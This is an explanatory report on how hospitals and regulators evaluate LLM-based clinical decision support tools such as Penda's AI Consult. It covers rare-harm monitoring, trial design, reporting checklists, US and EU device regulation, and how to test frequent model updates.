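Even a large trial can miss rare harms, but they add up in routine use. If an agent made one severe error per 1,000 patients, a network like Penda, with more than 1,000 visits a day, would have about one a day.

Monitoring that relies on reports can miss such errors. During Korom and colleagues' study, Penda investigated reported adverse events and found none that the tool's advice had directly caused. The review of 2024 records looked for harmful advice whether or not anyone had complained, and found it in 7.8% of visits. The two checks covered different versions of the tool and measured different things, but they show why a hospital should regularly review a random sample of visits as well as investigate reported problems.

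The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned which phrases avoided a red alert. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on the tool could erode clinicians' skills in the longer term. A hospital could check for this by occasionally switching the tool to silent mode for a random group of staff and comparing their work with their work before the tool was introduced.

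### Reporting rules and regulation

Two checklists cover what researchers should publish about studies in live care. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small early studies. Researchers following it report who the users were, how the team trained them, how often users followed or rejected the advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether the system changed during the study. The emergency-department pilot in which use declined was a first-stage DECIDE-AI evaluation, according to a summary of *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026).

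CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers should report the system's version, how they handled poor or missing input data, and how the system's output contributed to decisions. They should also analyse its errors. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and also published the tool's full instructions. Neither checklist sets a minimum standard for a system's performance.

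In the US, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to check the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely on them. A tumour-board agent that gives a source for every fact might qualify, but one that advises patients directly, or places orders without a clinician's review, would not.

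In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent body before sale. Its risk class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the product once it is on sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in such devices as high-risk, which adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Rules differ elsewhere, and Kenya's device regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

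Regulators can authorise an AI medical device without a trial showing that it benefits patients. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial. Most of these devices analyse scans, so the figures are weak evidence about language models.

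### Slow trials and fast-changing models

Many developers object that trials take too long. By the time a trial ends, they argue, the model it tested is out of date, and patients in the control group have gone without a useful tool.

The first part of the objection is partly right, because Agweyu and colleagues' trial tested GPT-4o, which newer models had long since overtaken by the time the results appeared. But recruitment took only 12 weeks, from April to July 2025. The team submitted the paper in December, and the journal accepted it the following June. Most of the delay came after the last patient joined, so publishing the results earlier would have helped more than shortening the trial.

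Withholding a tool harms patients if the tool works. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. But the later trial couldn't confirm that patients did better, and the 2024 version had put harmful advice into some patients' notes. While the benefit is this uncertain, patients in a control group are not clearly worse off. Few health systems can give a new tool to everyone on the same day, so they could choose at random which clinicians get it first.

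A full trial of every update is unrealistic, however. A trial would need about 32,000 patients to detect a reduction in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% with the usual 80% power, if it made the same allowance as Agweyu and colleagues for similarities among one clinician's patients. At their trial's pace, that would take about ten months, and the developer might have released another model by then.

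Regulators can approve a range of updates in advance. Under US law, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the regulator accepts the plan, those changes don't need a new application. This suits a revised alert threshold or a small change to the instructions. Replacing the language model is harder to cover, because nobody can list in advance what a new model will do differently.

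Another option is to keep the trial running. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to update models within a trial while monitoring them continuously. At Penda, a new version could first run on past records and then in silent mode. If it passed, a random half of the clinicians would get it while the rest kept the old one. To detect a fall in treatment errors from 48% to 43% of visits, reviewers would have to rate about 4,700 visits, fewer than Korom and colleagues' raters reviewed. Data on patients' health could build up over several versions.

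Combining versions in this way makes sense only while they do roughly the same job. If a new version could place orders and the old one could only give advice, the new version would need its own trial, because a clinician could no longer stop a mistake before it reached the patient.
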